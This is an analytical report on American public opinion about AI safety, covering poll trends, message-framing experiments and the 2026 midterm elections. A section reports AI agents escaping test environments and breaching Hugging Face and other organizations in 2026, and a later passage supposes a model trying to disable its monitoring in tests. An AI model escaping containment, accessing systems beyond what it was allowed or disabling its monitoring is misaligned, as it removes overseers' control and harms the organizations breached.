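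Opposition to nearby data centres rose by 12 points in four months, and among Republicans it rose from 39% to 54%. Opinion about AI can therefore change quickly, but the increase mainly shows how fast people respond to something they can see, since they can oppose a data centre without having any view on AI safety.

Although the national figures have barely moved, individuals can also change their minds without altering the totals. On whether AI's effect on the country would be positive or negative, the correlation between people's answers in the two Annenberg surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. For data centres it was 0.55. Part of the inconsistency is noise, since people with vague opinions may tick "somewhat negative" one month and "equal" the next. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), the pollster Shaw, whose firm helps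 to run the network's polls, said that attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid". The correlations give his view some support.

The table leaves out several well-known figures on catastrophic risk because the questions differ. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In April 2025, 56% worried AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 58% wanted strict regulation (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). In an August 2025 poll, 68% thought the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). In what appears to be the same poll, Government Technology reported that 58% feared AI could put humankind's future at risk. These figures suggest that a majority has taken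 the danger seriously since 2023, but the differences between them are too small, and the wordings too varied, to show a trend.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public heard about real containment failures. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Pointer, agents from major companies also breached the websites of research institutions and several government agencies, and OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model in September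 over safety concerns.

These incidents had some features of a focusing event. They were sudden, and they involved AI systems acting outside their developers' control, which the public had previously encountered mostly in fiction and forecasts. But they were much milder than a catastrophe. Most people did not experience the damage themselves, and someone who doesn't follow technology news may never have heard of Hugging Face.

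The Annenberg survey ended on July 19, just before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so it is mostly a picture of opinion before the news. Pew's latest wave on concern ended in June. To compare opinion before and after the disclosures, one has to combine three polls by different organizations. Pew asked about the pace of AI in February, YouGov in late July and AP-NORC in late September:

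| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

These figures cannot establish whether the break-ins changed opinion. The first column gives no sign of an effect, while the last shows a ten-point fall, as the incidents accumulated, in the share of people with a view who thought AI was moving too fast. However, Pew let people say that they were not sure, and the AP-NORC figures leave almost no room for such answers. Undecided people who must choose often pick the middle option, so the change in answer options could account for the whole fall. Even with identical questions, samples of this size could easily miss a real change of two or three points.

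Democrats and Republicans may have moved further apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two polls by different organizations. In YouGov's July poll, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought it was. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did. President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down, which could have discouraged Republicans from agreeing.

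The break-ins might also have deepened existing concerns without changing people's answers to these questions. Someone who thought in February that AI was moving too fast would give the same answer in September, even if a vague unease had become a serious worry. None of the three questions measures the intensity or salience of that concern, which is closer to what decides a vote. The polls rule out little more than a sudden change of mind among most of those who had been content with AI's pace.

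### Why nobody has yet observed a long quiet period

Americans' concern about AI may have stayed steady over three years of Pew surveys because they were constantly reminded of AI, even though those years brought no catastrophe. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and news about AI and jobs, schools and data centres reached people who never used it. New Orleans residents had less frequent reminders of hurricanes, and hurricane protection dropped far down their list of priorities within three years of Katrina. Pew's results therefore don't show that support for AI safety measures would last without such reminders.

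Much public concern about AI is about harms other than catastrophe. People who expect AI to destroy jobs or expose their data will continue to worry however long the world goes without a catastrophe. They may give the same answer to a general question about regulation for decades while losing interest in rules justified only by the risk of catastrophe. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, and they expect preferences to change with experience. They compare AI with nuclear power, where support for regulation has responded strongly to events. Support for safety measures could fall if a calm decade made AI seem less risky, but a survey conducted in a single month cannot show whether it would.

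The preparedness paradox, in which people dismiss a danger because precautions against it worked, can only occur after someone has taken the precautions. Most of the polls cover possible rules or regulation in general. They don't measure how people feel about a testing requirement after paying for it, directly or indirectly, through several years without an accident.

If support falls, pollsters will also need to work out how much of the fall is a mistake. Suppose no safety measure has changed the risk, and a voter thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year or no chance at all. After ten years without a catastrophe, the voter should still put the probability that the danger is real at 0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 1), or 45%. If the possible risk were 10% a year instead, the probability would be 26%. A large loss of concern would therefore be an overreaction at 2%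 but roughly right at 10%. In the July 2023 poll that Axios reported, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but voters would give that answer whether they thought the risk was 2% or 10% a year.

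## How the wording of the risk changes support

Campaigners for AI safety measures disagree about which harm to name first. Some would start with catastrophe, including human extinction, because many of the measures exist to prevent it. Others would start with harms people can easily picture, such as a lost job or a chatbot that harms a child, because these move people to act. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, but they have mostly measured concern about AI or which messages people find compelling, not support for a particular rule.

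### Catastrophe or near harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for warning people about near harms. They give three reasons people do not respond to warnings of extinction: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three reasons come from general psychology, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI.

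Google searches are also cited as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement on extinction risk, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. But searches measure curiosity rather than support, and someone who looks up AI regulation may well oppose it.

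The main argument for leading with catastrophe is that people worried about other harms may ask for measures that don't make frontier models safer. Someone afraid of losing a job, for example, may want retraining or a tax on automation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about near-term harms will lead legislators to require pre-release testing and independent audits, which could also guard against catastrophes. They concede that a campaign might instead get no further than age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. A member of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, describes a similar limit in Waging Nonviolence (2025). Activists won bans on facial recognition in cities such as San Francisco, but such campaigns have stayed local and have not joined into a wider movement.

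The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether warning people about one harm also increases their support for measures against another. Researchers could test this by showing people a message about jobs or children and then asking whether they support a rule that only reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### Eighteen messages in order

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

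Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was also last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People did not reject all messages about catastrophe, since weapons of mass destruction ranked third. They may respond better to dangers they already know from history and the news.

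The method ranks messages but cannot show whether any of them works. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 25% after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it more than doubled the number of signatures. If no message had any effect, people would still prefer some to others, and one theme would rank first. The survey could not tell these cases apart because it lacked a comparison group that read no message.

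People may also misjudge what would persuade them. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The scores also depend on which messages were tested, since each theme had only three. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Other messages about extinction might also have scored better.

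Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a funding proposal for message experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,600 people and eight conditions. In March 2026 the group reported a larger randomized trial of 3,467 British adults. Extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harms. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that extinction motivated people least, but job losses ranked first in their study, which did not include an environmental theme. Concern about environmental harms may not carry over to support for AI safety measures, because someone angry about a data centre's water use can be satisfied with a different site or a better cooling system.

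### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because, if attention is limited, people who start worrying about extinction may worry less about biased software or false information. *Big bang, low bar* describes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines differed in content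 but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The earlier results come from the first experiment for capability and the second for likelihood and impact:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
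|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of them would appear true by chance.

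Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports the distraction hypothesis, and it did not recur. The published p-value for the third experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall there was probably small. In the other rows, worry about immediate harms either rose or did not change. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes more generally that concerns about AI tend to add up rather than compete.

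That conclusion may hold for individuals, who can worry about two harms at once, but not for institutions. A legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The results also offer only modest encouragement to campaigners who want to lead with extinction. The headlines raised agreement with a belief about AI's capabilities by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two about the same if they occurred. People who rate extinction as no worse than misinformation may not be picturing extinction, or may be using the scale to express general unease.

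### Longer warnings

People seem to change their views more when they read or hear more than headlines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially between surveys taken just before and just after reading. The researchers included this group mainly to check that a single session could change opinions at all.

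Their main experiment, with 718 other participants, tested a subtler change of wording. Some read that AI systems "think" and "make decisions", while others read the same information in language that did not make the systems sound human. The wording had little or no effect. Campaigners' choice of such vocabulary may therefore matter less than which dangers they describe, at least for readers who see the text once. The study excluded anyone who failed a reading test, so the effect may be weaker on people who skim an article.

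In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after:

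| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median rose by one answer band, which overstates the change because the bands were wide. Most people (61%) did not change their estimate. The 15 people who knew a little about the subject changed the most. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

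The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and they already put the risk at about even odds before the talk began. About 180 people came, so the comparison leaves out half of them, including 40 who answered only the first survey and may have left early or lost interest. There was no comparison group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just listened to an argument may feel some pressure to agree with it. The survey shows that a long argument can persuade interested newcomers, but it gives little idea of how people would respond if they came across the same argument by accident. It also included no questions about measures that would require respondents to give something up.

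### Telling people what preparation saves

A message can also describe the benefit of prevention instead of the danger. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested this in *Ready When the Big One Comes?* by asking 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between natural disaster preparedness and relief. Everyone first read that disasters had caused more than $1 trillion in damage since the 1980s. One group also read that, according to experts, better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. A second group read about forms of relief, and a third read nothing more.

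People who read nothing more gave an average of $44.4 million to preparation. Information about Katrina raised this by $5.25 million, or about 12% (95% confidence interval: $3.5 million to $7.0 million). Information about relief made no difference. The effect of the Katrina information was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and larger among people who cared less about the environment.

The effect was small for such a strong claim. People who had just read that preparation could have prevented 93% of the damage still gave about half the money to relief. They may have doubted the figure, or felt that victims deserve help whatever it costs. The message combined a famous disaster, an appeal to experts and a statement that preparation is cheaper, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed people's minds.

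Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through disasters did not favour preparation more, whether exposure was measured by people's own accounts or by official records of injuries and damage in their county. People who reported the most exposure allocated $0.6 million more to preparation than those who reported little (confidence interval about −$1.3 million to +$2.5 million). Even the top of this range is less than half the effect of the Katrina message. Victims might have wanted more of both kinds of spending, which would leave the division unchanged, but they were also no more supportive than others of a proposed flood dam. Patience was a better predictor than exposure, and more patient people favoured both preparation and the dam.

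This finding counts against the theory that people act on dangers they can relate to their own lives. For example, a person whose chatbot gave harmful advice might demand compensation without becoming more interested in pre-release testing. But the result is only a correlation, and floods are familiar even to people who have never been in one, so people might learn more about AI from personal experience than they do about the weather.

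The Katrina message is hard to adapt to AI because it relied on a real disaster. A campaigner could use a smaller harm instead, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, but the public would have to accept that the same measures also help against larger harms.

### Giving the benefit a visible sign

Campaigners could also point to observable stand-ins for the harm that did not happen, such as dangerous behaviour caught in tests, counts of near misses, or comparisons with insurance or aviation. None of the AI studies by Trippenbach, Hoes, Hou, Kestin and their colleagues isolated the effect of any of these, so those studies don't show whether any of them would increase support.

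Test results come closest to showing what would have happened without a safeguard. A message might state that a model tried to disable its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs without a safeguard and in one of 100 with it. There is some evidence from outside AI that such messages could increase support. In the laboratory experiment in *Natural Disasters and the Intangibility of Risk Reduction*, participants paid more for prevention after they could see that their efforts had worked. But some readers might conclude that the developer has solved the problem, others that nobody should release such a model, and sceptics that the developer staged the test for publicity.

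Near misses have the advantage of happening outside tests, but how people interpret them depends heavily on the wording. "Safeguards stopped the attack" makes protection sound effective, while "only luck prevented serious damage" makes it sound inadequate. Either wording could raise support for new rules. The first could also lower it if people decide that existing protection is good enough, and the second could if they decide that rules do not work. Pollsters could have compared such wordings after the AI break-ins of 2026, but the polls before and after the disclosures asked about the pace of AI and did not vary the description of the incidents.

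Insurance is a familiar example of paying for something and hoping not to need it. Few homeowners think they wasted their premium because the house did not burn down. But insurance pays people after a loss, so it is more like relief than prevention, and homeowners know that houses burn. A fire sprinkler would be a more accurate comparison for a safety test, though it is less familiar as a yearly expense.

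Aviation is a better match because inspections aim to prevent accidents. Airlines also make so many flights that investigators can count accidents per million flights and see whether safety improves. The comparison works well for AI failures that are frequent enough to count, but poorly for a single catastrophe. A critic could fairly answer that aviation rules are based on records of real crashes.

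Comparisons with known dangers may be persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion even though no such war had happened. They attribute this to pictures of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War, which gave viewers something real to imagine. The articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues compared AI with nuclear weapons, but the articles contained so much other material that the effect of the comparison is unknown.

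### Messages from the other side

Outside experiments, people who read a warning about AI will also hear that safety measures cost too much, hold back innovation or help China. A message that does well on its own may do badly against a good counterargument, so a campaign could be misled by rankings from tests that leave out opposing arguments.

The nearest evidence on cost comes from the flood dam in Bechtel and Mannino's study. They told respondents that the dam would prevent about $20 million of damage and varied its price at random. Every version included the objection that the river flooded only once in ten years. On a scale from 10 to 100, support averaged 62.9 when the dam cost $14 million. It was only 4.8 points higher at $2 million, a price more than 85% lower, and 1.7 points higher at $8 million, which was not a statistically significant difference. If people react similarly to AI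 safety measures, arguments about the exact cost would change few minds, but these respondents had been told how much damage the dam would prevent.

In the University of Maryland's survey, majorities backed AI rules even after reading the argument about innovation. But because everyone read arguments on both sides, the survey does not show how much that argument reduced support. At the Harvard event, average estimates of the risk rose despite counterarguments, but these came from a moderator whose job was to question the speaker, not from an opponent trying to win.

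The argument about competition with China may be especially effective against warnings of catastrophe. If AI could become as powerful as nuclear weapons, a listener may conclude that the country must build it before its rivals do. The argument is much less likely to work against warnings about children, since few people would think that letting chatbots harm teenagers helps the United States compete with China. Opponents can answer warnings about jobs by arguing that strict rules would send jobs abroad. America's New Majority Project found that fear of China can soften support for restrictions, but it did not compare how the China argument affects different warnings.

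Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a warning about catastrophe, jobs or children, or no warning, and then a reply about cost, innovation or China, or no reply. This design has 4 × 4 = 16 groups. At 500 people per group, it would need 8,000 participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

### What happens after the message

All of these studies measured opinion in the same session or on the same evening, so they show what immediately raises concern or support but not what sustains it. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over a longer time could have effects that a single reading does not. It is just as possible that people would return to their earlier views within days.

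Follow-up surveys need many more people to detect whatever part of an effect remains. If a quarter of the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found on beliefs about existential risk lasted for a month, the difference would shrink from 0.25 points to about 0.06. Judging by the precision of their third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, a similar study would need roughly 25,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, even if nobody dropped out. Asking participants the same questions before and after would reduce this number.

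A warning can also do harm later, if it leads people to expect a disaster and none comes. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a campaigner is reliable or an alarmist. If the campaigner is reliable, the chance of a catastrophe in the next three years is whatever the campaigner stated. If the campaigner is an alarmist, it is only 1%. The legislature then adopts the measure that the campaigner wanted, and three years pass without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new estimate that the campaigner is reliable:

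| Stated chance of catastrophe without the measure | If the listener ignores the measure | If the campaigner had said the measure would cut the chance by nine-tenths, and the listener remembers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 50% |
| 50% | 34% | 49% |
| 90% | 9% | 48% |

If three calm years follow a warning, a campaigner who worded it cautiously loses little trust, while one who called the harm nearly certain loses almost all of it. If the measure was adopted, this is the preparedness paradox applied to a person's reputation, because listeners hold the calm years against the campaigner although the measure may have produced them. Campaigners can protect themselves by stating in advance what they expect with and without the measure. If they bring up the measure only afterwards, listeners may hear an excuse. But the same precaution would protect an alarmist equally well, because listeners could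 then learn almost nothing from three calm years about who was right.

Vivid language adds to the problem if people remember the disaster described but not its odds. Someone who heard "a one in five chance" may recall only that an expert predicted the end of the world. The AI experiments could not detect this effect, because each gave people a warning and asked for their opinions before they could know whether the prediction was right. Testing for it would require following people past the date by which the disaster was predicted and then giving them a second warning.

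Warnings based on test results are less likely to lose credibility when no harm follows. If a campaigner reports that a model tried to disable its monitoring in a test, a year without incidents does not make the report false. It can still weaken any prediction the campaigner drew from the test, so the campaigner needs to state the two separately.

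## Whether voters act on AI safety at elections

People can tell a pollster they want AI safety rules without giving up anything else they want. In an election, they have one vote per office, and a voter who chooses a candidate because of AI may have to overlook the candidate's views on prices or abortion. AI was a prominent subject in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, during President Trump's second term. Democrats won both houses of Congress, voters approved about 40 local limits on data centres, and two rival funding networks spent more than $110 million to elect candidates who shared their views on AI regulation. These results provide very little evidence about whether people will vote for protection against a catastrophe they may never see.

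### AI money on both sides

Both networks worked mainly through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that draws on The Intercept's analysis of federal records, says the network planned to build a huge fund, punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and help friendly ones in both parties. The network says it wants a single national framework for AI, which reporters at the news site NOTUS call a euphemism for overriding state AI laws. Scripps News (2026) reports that the network had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

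Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First some months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency requirements for developers of frontier models, export controls on advanced chips, and no preemption of state laws. Its nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million himself. HR NEWS reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns.

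Companies and investors with a commercial interest in AI paid for much of both campaigns. This makes it hard for voters to judge a rule by its sponsor, as they might in Gailmard and Patty's model. A voter who knew only that Anthropic was funding one side and OpenAI's president the other could not tell which side's rules would make AI safer.

### Why the win counts say little about voters

NDTV Profit (2026), in a report from Bloomberg, gives the networks' results:

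| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races still uncalled |

The difference in success rates mostly reflects whom the networks chose to support. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. If a network backed 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning and eight with an even chance, it could expect about 43 wins without changing any votes. Public First put nearly a quarter of its money into one contested primary and lost it.

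Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The best known was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who received between $2 million and $4.8 million in support, depending on which committees one counts, and lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Graham and the other two losing candidates the article names were all Republicans, in a year when Republicans also lost in many places where the AI industry was not involved. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, did campaign on technology, but she called for more protection for children online and phone-free schools, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Parents can see the benefits of those measures.

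Most voters in November also had little exposure to this spending. HR NEWS reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Electing Leading the Future's candidates did not necessarily advance its policy. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Even candidates with the industry's backing seem to have thought that rules were popular, which gives some support to the view that the public wants prevention and suggests that not all officials misjudge the public. But candidates can easily promise guardrails without saying what they would cost.

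### Three authors of AI laws

Alex Bores, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener each wrote a prominent state AI law before running for the House of Representatives. Their races are an obvious place to look for evidence that voters reward or punish legislators for such laws.

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent more to help him, $15 million according to NDTV Profit and about $13 million according to HR NEWS. He lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who led 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. The governor and the retiring congressman had endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him.

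This race is in one way a better test than the other two, because the national swing to the Democrats could not have decided a contest between Democrats. But it was a vote on AI rules only if voters saw a difference between Bores and Lasher on those rules, and many may have chosen based on how well connected each candidate was. The effect of the money is just as uncertain. HR NEWS reports that many observers suggested the attacks had helped Bores by giving him a chance to run as an opponent of the AI industry, and Bores said they had drawn attention to AI.

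Rutinel's race is better evidence that a record on AI can help a candidate. Miller and colleagues report that he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th District, and he won. However, state AI laws deal with much besides catastrophe, and Rutinel, a Democrat, ran in a very good year for his party.

Wiener won a House seat in California, also with help from Public First. NDTV Profit credits him with one of the country's most sweeping state AI laws but does not describe his platform. His win shows that a legislator can write such a law and still be elected, but not that doing so wins votes. All three results fit the prediction that legislators gain and lose little by voting for prevention. They also fit a modest electoral reward, and three races this different cannot show which is right.

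### How much AI weighed with voters

Several polls asked how much AI mattered, and the answers vary enormously with the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives the main concerns in CNN's exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted or are about to. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and NDTV Profit report NBC's exit poll:

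| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| CNN exit poll | Top concern | 39% economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy, 3% crime |
| NBC exit poll | Importance of data centres to the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| NBC exit poll | A new data centre in the community | 76% opposed |
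| NBC exit poll | AI's effect on society | About two-thirds expected more harm than help |

The 3% who named data centres as their most important issue and the 56% who called them crucial or a major factor do not contradict each other. A voter can name only one most important issue, so the 3% leaves out everyone who ranked data centres second. Voters can call any number of issues crucial, and some of the 56% would have voted the same way without data centres. CNN's figures don't help, because the six concerns add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list.

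CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. American networks often share exit-poll interviews, so this may not independently confirm NBC's figure. In an AP-NORC survey before the election, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI among voters' concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

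The Daily Caller News Foundation describes the 56% as voters for whom "AI and data centers" were important, but CBS News and Nazzaro and Frazin describe a question about data centres alone. A farmer worried about groundwater could answer "crucial" without an opinion about AI models. The question about harm to society is closer to AI safety, but it covers every kind of harm and does not show whether people's views on it affected their votes.

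Two polls suggest that the Democrats' position on data centres helped them more than their position on AI in general. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll in September, which would be surprising if fear of AI had drawn many voters to the Democrats. Climate Power, an advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll on data centres that found a 21-point Democratic advantage among battleground voters, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). The group has an interest in that result, and the two polls covered different voters at different times.

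### A swing that would have happened anyway

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. CBS News (2026) attributes their success to frustration with the economy and calls the election a referendum on Trump. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026), based on a survey of voters in all 50 states, describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. A Democrat who favoured AI safety rules therefore had a good chance of winning regardless of what voters thought of the rules.

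The swing also makes some statistics look more impressive than they are. CBS News reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But Democrats won the House vote by about 54% to 44%, if the groups in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) are weighted by size. About 54% of data centre opponents would therefore have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

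### Data centres and electricity bills

There is better evidence that data centres had some effect of their own. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Among opponents of a local data centre, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with intending to vote Democratic after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic traits. This does not establish which came first. Some people may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them, in which case their dislike of Trump explains both their opinion and their vote.

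If one in ten of the voters who called data centres crucial had switched from Republican to Democrat over the issue, that would be 2.3% of the electorate. Each switch takes a vote from one party and adds one to the other, so the margin would move by 4.6 points. That is less than half of the Democrats' national lead but nearly all of Sherrod Brown's lead of about five points in the Ohio Senate race. Data centres were a campaign issue there, and CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed them favoured Brown. Data centres could therefore have decided close races without explaining the national result. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

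Evidence from campaign advertising points the other way. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, notes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Democrats had less to gain from the subject because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, for example, halted new permits after promoting his state as a centre of AI development, and still lost. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

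The local ballot measures are the clearest sign of what people wanted, because voters decided on them separately from candidates. Reason reports that opponents of data centres won 39 of 41 measures. Talking Points Memo counts 40 approvals out of 41, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities. By all these counts, voters were willing to give up data centres and any jobs and tax revenue that came with them. But they could expect to notice the benefit themselves, in a quieter neighbourhood or a lower electricity bill.

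### Jobs and distrust of technology money

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that voters also associate data centres with losing their jobs, energy prices and corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs". If he is right, some of the opposition to data centres was about work, and a vote cast for that reason would be for protection against a harm that people can observe.

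Distrust of rich donors could have changed votes even among people who don't fear AI. Miller and colleagues report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. But donors often spend most where their side is in danger, so a defeat after heavy spending does not show that the spending caused it. And a voter who punishes a candidate for taking an AI investor's money does not necessarily support the rules that investor opposes.

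### What was left for catastrophic risk

In the August survey, people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry, and one of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before mass deployment. If 13% of the voters who called data centres crucial also felt this distrust, they would make up about 3% of the electorate, though some of them would have been thinking of jobs, privacy or billionaires rather than safety. This estimate is rough, and the share who voted on AI safety could be higher, because someone who feared a catastrophe could have voted on that fear without caring about data centres.

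Some politicians talked about catastrophe. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election with 59% of the vote, said that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. The remark combines a warning about AI with an attack on the people who make it, so a voter who liked it might have liked only the attack. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) also reports that winning Democrats in Georgia and other states had taken hard-line positions on data centres.

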